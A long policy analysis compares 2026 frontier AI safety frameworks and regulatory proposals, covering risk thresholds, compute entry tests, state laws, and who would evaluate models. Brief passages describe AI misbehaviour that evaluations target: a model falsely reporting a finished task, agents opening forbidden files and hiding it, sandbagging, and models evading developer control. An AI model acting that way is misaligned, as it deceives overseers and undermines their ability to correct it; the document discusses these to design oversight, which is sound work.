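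Cohere (2025) estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm in the workplaces where customers use its models. Its example of a high risk is a model that summarises job applications in a discriminatory way. It rates malware as potentially very severe but unlikely, because employers usually control how staff use company systems. Cohere says the risks would be different if the same model were used in a consumer chatbot.

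Cohere is sceptical of capability thresholds, which it says deal with risks that are "speculated to arise". It argues that research on biological risk had neglected the steps of an attack beyond obtaining information, and had not systematically compared language models with the internet. This was a fair criticism of much of the early work. But Cohere's alternative depends heavily on its customers. When they run a model on their own computers, Cohere cannot see their data, so it cannot check whether they have the workplace controls on which it bases its low estimate for malware.

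### Where companies allow for added risk

Meta's 2025 test was an extreme form of marginal-risk reasoning, since a model would not reach the critical level if attackers could use another model instead. Google DeepMind's biology and cyber thresholds use a milder form, because they apply only when a model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

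Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Since February 2026, competitors have figured in Anthropic's policy mainly in the conditions on its promises to delay.

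Under these clauses, OpenAI's model would still cross the threshold, and the company would have to explain publicly why it was relaxing the safeguards. Meta's old test, in its 2025 wording, could instead keep a model below the critical level because a substitute existed.

### The same model under two rules

Suppose a developer has finished a model called Beta. In three of ten attempts, Beta takes over a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm. Six months earlier, a rival released the weights of Alpha, a model with the same score, so anyone can download and run it.

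If the capability threshold is one undetected takeover in ten attempts, Beta has crossed it. Its developer must then protect the weights and put safeguards in place before release, regardless of Alpha.

Under Meta's 2025 test, the developer would have to decide whether the attack would occur without Beta. It would, since attackers can download Alpha, so Beta is not critical. Beta could still be high risk if it gave attackers significant uplift. In a hypothetical trial, 20 teams of moderately skilled people attempt the attack under each of three conditions. Two teams succeed with ordinary tools, nine with Alpha and ten with Beta. Beta's uplift is 40 percentage points compared with ordinary tools, but 5 compared with Alpha.

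In an uplift study as Meta defines it, the control group can use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. Against that baseline, the relevant figure is 5 points, so the developer could reasonably rate Beta as moderate and release it.

Meta's 2026 version would probably reverse that conclusion. Beta's network result matches one of the examples that confirm a high rating, and the scenario compares the cost of an attack with its cost without frontier AI. Alpha is therefore no longer part of the baseline, and Beta needs safeguards, as it would under the capability threshold. But Meta kept the old definition of an uplift study, so a developer relying on such a study could still reach the 5-point figure. The document therefore contains both baselines, and Meta does not say which takes precedence.

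The two rules give different results only because Alpha came first. If Beta had been the earlier model, both rules would have required safeguards. The "uniquely enable" test also gives a strange result when two companies are about to release equally capable models. Each company can argue that the attack would happen without its own model, so both can go ahead with their releases. Similarly, if two people each started a fire large enough to burn down the same house, each could argue that the house would have burned down anyway.

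Two models with equal scores may also pose different risks. Running Alpha might require expensive hardware and the skill to set it up, while Beta might be available through a website for a few dollars. Criminals without the hardware would gain a great deal from Beta. Meta allows its assessors to consider such costs and barriers, and anyone applying the marginal test carefully would have to consider them.

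### Predicting what attackers will do

The argument for outcome-based thresholds is that safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Filters block biologists, and restrictions on hacking tools keep them from people who defend networks. Meta argued in 2025 that starting from outcomes avoids "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". If Beta's safeguards would only lead attackers to use Alpha instead, they would hinder Beta's legitimate users while protecting few potential victims.

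To apply a threshold based on likely outcomes, a company has to predict who would attack, what they could afford and which tools they would choose. A capability threshold also rests on predictions, because someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous. Once it is written, though, staff can apply it without estimating the black-market price of a break-in, which Meta's 2025 cyber scenarios used as a point of comparison.

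Meta acknowledged at the time that the science did not allow definitive measurements of uplift, so its assessments relied on expert judgement and senior staff gave final approval. This makes the company's decision harder to challenge, because outsiders cannot easily repeat a private judgement about how much a model would help criminals, as they could a hacking test.

Industries that regulate by likelihood and severity usually have better evidence than is available for AI. An airline regulator can use data from decades of flights, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. AI companies also have not matched the general practice of those industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, using practices from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found a median score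 of 18%. That figure covers frameworks of every kind, so it does not show that outcome-based ones are worse, but outcome-based frameworks depend more on a company's ability to estimate risk.

### The rising baseline

A baseline that includes the latest models rises with every release. Suppose the annual chance of a severe attack is 1%, and companies ignore any release that increases it by less than a tenth. Ten releases that each increase it by 9% would more than double it, to about 2.4% (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.37), without any company having to act. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this "risk creep", which can happen even if every estimate is correct.

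Cohere's rule for launching a model has a similar weakness. Cohere considers a new model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with earlier versions. If each version did 2% worse than the last on a safety test, and Cohere regarded 2% as insignificant, the tenth new version would score about 18% below the original. The rule also sets no limit on dangerous abilities that the tests do not measure.

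One remedy is to fix the baseline, so that small increases add up until a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic does this for novel biological weapons by comparing a new model with the best models of 2023, and Meta's net-new condition leaves general-purpose AI out of the baseline altogether. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful over time for deciding whether to release a model. By 2030, a comparison with 2023 would show how much AI had changed the danger since then, but it would be little help in judging whether withholding one more model would make anyone safer.

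Companies that prefer a moving baseline can reply that no single developer controls the total risk. If Alpha is already on thousands of computers, strict safeguards on Beta will not remove it, and the total risk is a matter for governments, which can make rules for every developer. These companies can also point to OpenAI's conditions, which require it to stay more protective than its least careful rival. Under those conditions, OpenAI could not lower its safeguards to that rival's level, but it could come close.

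This reply is strongest when the rival model is open-weight, because nobody can recall the copies. It is much weaker when the rival sells access through its own servers, because that company could later add safeguards or a government could order it to. If Beta's developer had meanwhile published Beta's weights, arguing that they added no risk, attackers would still have the ability after the rival restricted its model.

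## Which models and developers the proposed rules would cover

The 2026 proposals use an entry test to define which developers count as frontier developers. The test is a condition that a developer or model must meet before the other duties apply.

### Four entry tests

Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a developer only if it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

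The compute threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic accepted nine months earlier, when it endorsed California's SB 53. Anthropic (2025) called that law's threshold of 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it.

Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and no financial test. It considers any FLOP threshold both too broad and too narrow, and wants a capability standard to replace it "promptly". Either the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology or the industry-funded regulator Google proposes would write the standard. It would cover models that could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) tools. It would not cover a model that could automate AI research but lacked both of these abilities, although Anthropic and OpenAI both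 want rules to address the danger of automated AI research.

Hassabis would classify a model as "Frontier-class" based on its scores on his standards body's benchmarks, not on compute. The body would update the benchmarks regularly as AI advances. Google's standard describes a fixed level of danger, so more models will reach it as AI improves, including some from small companies. If Hassabis's benchmarks became more demanding as the best models improved, the number of covered models would stay small, but a model that was Frontier-class in 2026 could lose that status by 2028 without having become safer.

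OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before release and wants independent assessments of developers above "specified capability thresholds", but it does not define which models qualify and leaves the thresholds for others to set. For more basic duties, such as publishing a safety framework, it would build on three state laws that all use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A developer could therefore make a good guess from OpenAI's blueprint about whether it would have to publish a framework, but not about whether CAISI would test its models.

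### Applying the compute tests

Engineers commonly estimate training compute with this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

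The models in this table are illustrative.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Medium | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The medium model meets Anthropic's compute test but not Google's initial one, and the large model meets both. The small model meets neither, however capable it is. It could still qualify under Google's later standard or Hassabis's benchmarks if it performed well enough.

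Anthropic's financial test can exempt a company that trains a large model. If a start-up trained the large model, earned $100 million a year from AI and spent $600 million on research, Anthropic's rules would not apply to it, though they would apply to a richer company whose model used a fifth of the compute. Google's initial test would cover the start-up. Anthropic's test would cover it too if its investors paid for $1.1 billion of research the following year.

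*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses training compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI. These give a rough idea of how many models each threshold would cover. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would increase the number of covered models from three to about eighteen.

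The count is probably far from complete. None of the three models is from Anthropic or Google, yet Anthropic described SB 53 as governing systems built by developers "like Anthropic". Outsiders probably lack the data to estimate the compute used to train many newer models.

### Why lawmakers use compute, and what it misses

Developers know in advance how much compute a training run will use, so those that the law covers can protect the weights from the first day of training. The figure is also hard to dispute because it comes from records of chips and hours rather than anyone's opinion of the danger.

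California has written these preferences into law. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well but is harder for outsiders to verify, because the developer holds the records.

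The main weakness of a compute threshold is that the same ability takes less compute to train over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 4 × 10²⁵ in one year, and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two and 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three. A new model with that ability would fall below Google's initial threshold after one year and below Anthropic's after three.

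Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can be quicker still. The small model in the table could have learned from millions of answers written by the large one, and its own training compute would still be 2.7 × 10²⁴. New York's legislators tried to close this gap with an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which CSIS reports covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The final version dropped the clause, which would not have covered small, powerful models made by other techniques.

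Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model. For the medium model, processing 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations (2 × 200 billion × 100 million), or 1/600,000 of its training compute. Adding the compute for an attack of that size to the training total would hardly ever push a model over the threshold, even though the attack's success could depend on it.

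California governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The EU lets its AI Office designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. SB 53 gives no official that power. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, but left the matter to future legislation.

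### Testing a model to learn whether it must be tested

A capability test avoids these problems by measuring ability directly, but it is circular because it is supposed to determine which developers must evaluate their models, and a developer cannot know whether a model meets the test without evaluating it. If every developer had to check, thousands of small firms and university laboratories would have to run hacking and biology evaluations to show that they were exempt. Requiring checks only from developers who suspect that their models meet the test would give developers a reason to avoid finding out.

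Regulators could avoid this circularity by applying a cheap filter first. They could use compute to pick out the models worth testing, then use capability tests to decide which of those face the full duties. However, they would never test the small model in the table. Google's plan does not combine the two, since its capability standard replaces the compute threshold. A benchmark cheap enough for anyone to run could also serve as the filter. Hassabis's scheme could work like this if the standards body ran the benchmarks on every new model, but he does not explain who would test a model whose developer believed it was exempt.

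Developers could also influence their models' scores. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could test its model with few tokens and poor tools, then truthfully report the low score. Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry "significant prestige", which would encourage high scores while the scheme was voluntary. Once a model had to pass an assessment before its release in the United States, some companies might prefer to score just below the threshold.

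If a developer tests its model after training and finds that it is covered, it is also too late to protect the weights during training. The developer could test partly trained versions, but it would then need a rule for when to start testing.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March that aligned the RAISE Act with California's law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

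All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) as well as the original run, so a developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on later training would exceed the threshold. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a model trained only on DNA sequences would probably fall outside all three laws regardless of its compute, although it is the kind of specialised model Newsom had warned about.

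The laws divide developers into two tiers. Any company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. A large frontier developer is one that, combined with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also follow a published safety framework and summarise its risk assessments.

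That revenue can come from any business. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales and no AI income would be a large frontier developer if it trained the large model. Under Anthropic's test, the chain would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up with $100 million in revenue would be in the lower tier in all three states, even if it spent more than that on research.

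The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research.

The laws direct the heavier duties at "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

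- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording as the other two laws. Its cyberattack provision might not cover an attack in which a gang directed a model step by step to shut down a chain of hospitals, however many patients died, because the gang would be overseeing the model. Google's proposed standard would count the model's help in such an attack. The words "single incident" could also exclude a campaign of 100 separate thefts of $50 million each, totaling $5 billion.

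The laws exclude the risk from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. For information, this settles what baseline to compare a model against, a dispute that complicates outcome-based thresholds. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a competitor's model that gives the same answers.

Support from the companies has varied. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that legislators narrowed New York's RAISE Act after pressure from the technology industry. OpenAI's blueprint now supports all three laws.

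Anthropic and OpenAI both backed SB 315 in Illinois, although Munis (2026) had reported in April that they were supporting opposing bills in the state. OpenAI was then supporting SB 3444. That bill would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in compute, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. Three technology trade groups opposed SB 315, arguing that its audit requirement was premature, according to *Show Your Work* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Google says it has supported state laws of this type but does not name any.

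### Open-weight models

None of the three laws exempts models whose weights anyone can download. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for copying or modification, so a developer that publishes weights must provide the same transparency report as one that sells access. Hassabis's proposal would also cover both open and closed models from any country and put open-source representatives on the standards body's board.

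Treating open-weight and closed models equally works less well in practice, because many of the duties assume that the developer still controls the model. The state laws require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and Google's and OpenAI's security proposals also cover only unreleased weights. Anthropic would let a government, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use, but this cannot work once people have downloaded the weights. Protections for an open-weight model therefore depend almost entirely on what the developer does before release.

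Someone who downloads a covered model and removes its refusal training does not usually become a frontier developer under SB 53. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the law's threshold, and removing refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that. The original developer may never hear about the change. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. This allowance is fair to the developer, but it leaves nobody with a duty to assess the modified model.

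California and New York place these duties only on developers, so companies that host other people's models are not covered. If a foreign laboratory released a covered model and ignored the law, the American cloud company running it would have no duty to test it. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That would affect a foreign developer that wanted government customers, but not one that sold only to other customers or gave its model away.

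### Whether thresholds protect incumbents

In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill, and he repeated the charge that large companies want rules that hold back smaller rivals. In his post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

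Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations is a low threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Many start-ups could raise that much, and the price will fall. Audits and risk reports also cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost a large one.

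But compute is only half of the test Anthropic published in June. The other half is financial, and a start-up that spent $14 million on a training run and earned $20 million would be far below both limits. Sacks's objection is strong if the draft bill drops those limits, but otherwise it applies to few start-ups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it distinguishes between large and small companies. He did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". A bipartisan draft in Congress would go further and exempt every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such exemptions can favour start-ups, which could release a large model under fewer duties than their established rivals if they stay below the limits.

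Such laws do give established companies one advantage. In a statement on SB 315 reported by Governing, Anthropic described the law's requirements as practices that leading laboratories "already follow voluntarily". Complying costs those companies little extra, while a fast-growing rival has to build the same systems as soon as it passes the revenue threshold. With that threshold at $500 million, though, the rival should be able to pay for them.

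The charge is more convincing against proposals that let the industry help write the tests. Google's regulator would have industry representatives on its board alongside independent directors, and Hassabis's standards body would at first develop its evaluations in consultation with the Frontier Labs. A company with this influence could favour tests that its own next model would pass easily. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would later write its own secret tests, which would reduce this risk, but the companies would still have helped shape the first set.

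Exempting small companies also carries a safety risk, because a pathogen designed with a start-up's model is as deadly as one designed with Google's. The exemption is reasonable while dangerous abilities remain too expensive for small companies to develop, but if efficiency keeps tripling each year, they may soon be able to afford them. Anthropic's proposed agency could respond when it reviews the criteria each year, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature would then have to pass.

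## What would have to be tested, and by whom

Under all four proposals, developers would test their strongest models for a short list of severe dangers, and someone outside the company would check their work. The proposals differ on the list, the timetable and how much the public would see. They differ most on whether the checker should be a government agency, an evaluator the developer hires, or a regulator the industry pays for.

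| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, misalignment, progress towards self-improving AI | Benchmarks for cyber and CBRN | Cyber, biology and other high-risk areas, plus deception and bypassing of guardrails |
| At release | System card for a more capable or less protected model | CAISI evaluation | Developer attests that it followed its own framework | Developer shares the model up to 30 days ahead |
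| Between releases | Risk report every six months, with regular outside reviews | Annual audit and periodic technical assessments | Annual audit | Joint work on critical vulnerabilities |
| Evaluator | Independent evaluators, ideally a government agency later | CAISI, plus private auditors and assessors | Private auditors under an industry-funded regulator | Industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies |
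| What the public sees | Framework, system cards, risk reports, outside reviews | Framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Framework, but not audit reports | Model cards, as a recommended practice |

### The dangers on each list

Anthropic's list includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, which OpenAI and Google both include. It also covers automated research only in "key domains" that could worsen one of the other three dangers, so a developer would not have to test whether its model could automate battery research.

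OpenAI adds misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the development of better AI. A model can be misaligned long before anyone loses control of it. For example, a model that falsely reports finishing a task may be misaligned even if an engineer can switch it off at any moment.

The duty to track self-improvement is harder to apply because there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI admits this and would have CAISI develop the measurements with developers, academics and security agencies. Khan (2026), who reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, objects that a duty to monitor something undefined cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists. A pass mark would have to wait for that measurement, but developers could report rough figures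 sooner, such as how much AI speeds up their own research, which METR has already tried to estimate for Anthropic.

Google would start with benchmarks for cyber and CBRN only. Government specialists already know a good deal about both, and a cyberattack on a test network either works or fails. Auditors would cover other dangers by checking whether each company had followed its own safety framework. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has a threshold for AI research, so an auditor would look at how the company applied it. If a company deleted such a threshold, the auditor would have nothing to check for that danger.

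Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, lists more things to test than Google does. He suggests testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for signs of deception and for attempts to get around safety guardrails. A tester might set a task that is much quicker to finish if the agent opens a forbidden file, then check whether it opens the file and whether it reports doing so. Assessors would also check that people can read the text a model produces while it reasons, because without it they would have much less evidence of deception.

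### When developers would test, and how often

Anthropic would require a developer to produce a system card when it puts a model on general release, if the model is materially more capable in one of the four areas or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. This would leave out limited releases such as Claude Mythos Preview, which went to about fifty organisations. It is also unclear whether a developer would need a system card after loosening the filters on a model already on sale, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in August.

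The six-monthly risk report would partly fill this gap. It would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier model that its own staff use. For each of the four areas, it would assess the residual risk. Anthropic already publishes such reports every three to six months, so this part of the law would require no more of the company than its own policy does.

OpenAI proposes that the main test take place before public release. CAISI would examine the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk of the deployed system, and would have to finish by a legal deadline. If CAISI couldn't finish for lack of time or staff, the developer could release the model anyway. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed certain thresholds, which OpenAI leaves policymakers to set. Because a test at release would miss models that are never released, OpenAI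 would add periodic technical assessments that cover highly capable internal models.

Hassabis would have developers share a model "up to 30 days before release". As written, this is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would comply. A full 30 days would be hard to fit into current schedules. Anthropic released three models that needed a judgement on novel biological weapons in about ten weeks this autumn. Three consecutive 30-day reviews would have taken about thirteen weeks, so the standards body would have had to overlap some of them.

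Google's proposal would require the least before a release. The developer would attest that it had followed its published framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and risk reduction. It would also give the government early access to any model that advanced the state of the art in a sensitive national security field. The outside check would come in the annual audit, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

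### Testing the safeguards and the company's security

Evaluators need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed to test its capabilities, because refusals hide what it can do. They also need the version that customers will use, to test whether the safeguards work. OpenAI's proposed CAISI evaluation covers both capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would have evaluators gather information about safeguards and would give them access to the developer's most capable models, but it doesn't specify that they must get a version without refusals.

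Of the four, only Anthropic proposes compulsory penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into the company. The tests would cover the model weights, secret algorithms, training infrastructure and insider threats. The developer would tell the government which categories of weakness the testers found and how far it had got in fixing them. OpenAI would require protections for unreleased weights and have outside assessors review them. Google would have each company describe its protections in its safety framework.

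Evaluators also create a security risk, because someone could steal a model from them. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators with sensitive access to maintain protections that match the danger. The risk grows if one body tests every developer's models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every frontier laboratory would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

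### How a benchmark becomes a legal standard

Congress would name a body to choose the tasks, set a passing score and specify how to run the test, rather than write biology questions into a statute. Under Google's plan, the regulator would work with federal experts to keep a repository of standards and benchmarks. Hassabis would give the job to the standards body he proposes.

Benchmarks are best suited to the early stages of an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a common sequence in which a developer first compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it probably needs no further biology tests. If not, experts test for a particular bottleneck, such as whether the model can help novices carry out laboratory procedures. If they find no remaining bottleneck,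 they simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model. A law that set only a benchmark score would require only the first step, which takes the fewest resources and provides the least information.

The testing conditions matter as much as the questions. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 36%, although it was right on 90% of the questions it attempted. If someone removed its refusal training, it might score close to 90%. A legal standard would therefore have to specify whether refusals count as failures and how many attempts, tokens and tools the model gets. The Forum advises developers to vary the wording of questions, run tests several times and check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model).

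Held-out tests, whose questions are kept secret, prevent developers from training their models on the test questions. Suppose a developer must show that its model refuses dangerous requests, and the standards body has published the 500 requests it uses. The developer could train the model until it refused 98% of those requests but still answered a third of similar ones in new wording. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write secret tests, which would expose this. But companies would help develop the early tests, so they would know much more about those.

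He would also update the tests "perhaps quarterly to start" and replace those that had become too easy, which can happen quickly, as it did with AISI's expert hacking puzzles. But each replacement test needs a new limit. If the limit stayed at 60%, a dangerous model that reached it on the spring test might score only 45% on a harder summer test and be freed from its duties. To set the new limit, the body would have to run older models on both tests and work out which scores are equivalent.

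Frequent updates are also legally awkward. Khan points out that US agencies must normally publish a proposed binding rule, invite comments and give reasons for changing it. That process is hard to complete every three months, and the public cannot comment on secret questions. An agency could publish its method and passing score for comment and keep only the questions secret. This would fit Khan's recommendation that CAISI publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

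### CAISI, private evaluators or an industry-funded regulator

OpenAI favors CAISI because, it argues, only the government has the classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that some tests require. A company can ask biologists whether a model's advice would work, but it can't easily find out which weapons a hostile group is trying to build.

CAISI is far from able to do this for every frontier release. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the same article. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies roughly $100 million a year. OpenAI accepts that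 the centre isn't ready, and proposes making evaluations mandatory only once the centre has enough expertise and capacity.

Its independence from politicians is also in doubt. ABC News reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report of plans to move three senior officials to the White House. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A public evaluator can face this kind of pressure even if it takes no money from the companies.

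Anthropic would start with private evaluators. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. Anthropic says a government agency would ideally be able to do the same work, and might eventually replace the private evaluators.

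Google's industry-funded regulator would be called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It would be modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee the FARO. Developers would become members once they had built a frontier model. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries and hire people with AI expertise, which is an advantage over a small federal office. Its staff could also hold security clearances.

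The FARO would begin with procedural audits, which check whether a company followed its own framework. Substantive audits, which test the model against an external standard, would come later. Suppose a company's framework requires its model to refuse 80% of dangerous requests, the national standard is 95%, and the model refuses 82%. The company would pass a procedural audit but fail a substantive one. Procedural audits can catch a company that breaks its commitments, but they are easier to pass when the company commits to less.

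Starting with procedural audits, as Google proposes, makes sense while there are no agreed standards. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring at first, because a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date. OpenAI's annual audits would be procedural too, but CAISI would test the models separately. Google sets no date for moving to substantive audits. Until then, under its plan, a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass its audit every year.

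### Confidential audits and published reviews

Google would limit auditors to predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, to keep reviews consistent and protect trade secrets. The audited company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. Confidentiality is clearly useful when an auditor discovers a way to steal model weights. The limit on documents is harder to justify, because the company writes its own model cards and an auditor who reads nothing else will struggle to discover what it left out.

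Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, covering the quality of the reasoning, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement about the level of risk. Evaluators could not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including any about how the developer had treated them. Redactions should still allow a reader of the public version to reach much the same conclusion about risk as someone who has seen everything.

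METR (2026) has already tried this kind of review on the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. It published its original review alongside the updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. A confidential audit might have led to the same revisions, but outsiders would not have known what had been wrong.

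OpenAI's proposal falls between the two. Developers would publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded, while the periodic technical assessments would go to CAISI. Companies could redact their own transparency reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan thinks these categories are broad enough "to absorb almost anything", and notes that an audit of whether a company followed its framework would not examine the redactions. She suggests filing a full version with a regulator. This would be a sensible addition to any of the proposals, because the regulator could check for omissions without the dangerous details being published.

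Nguyen and colleagues propose different levels of disclosure from the start, with ratings made public, findings shared confidentially with the laboratory, and details of dangerous capabilities classified. Google's concern about sensitive findings would then not justify keeping the whole audit secret.

### Testing arrangements in 2026

Much of this testing already happens by agreement. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements allow the government to test models before and after release, and that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.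 The government has also written a voluntary testing framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it.

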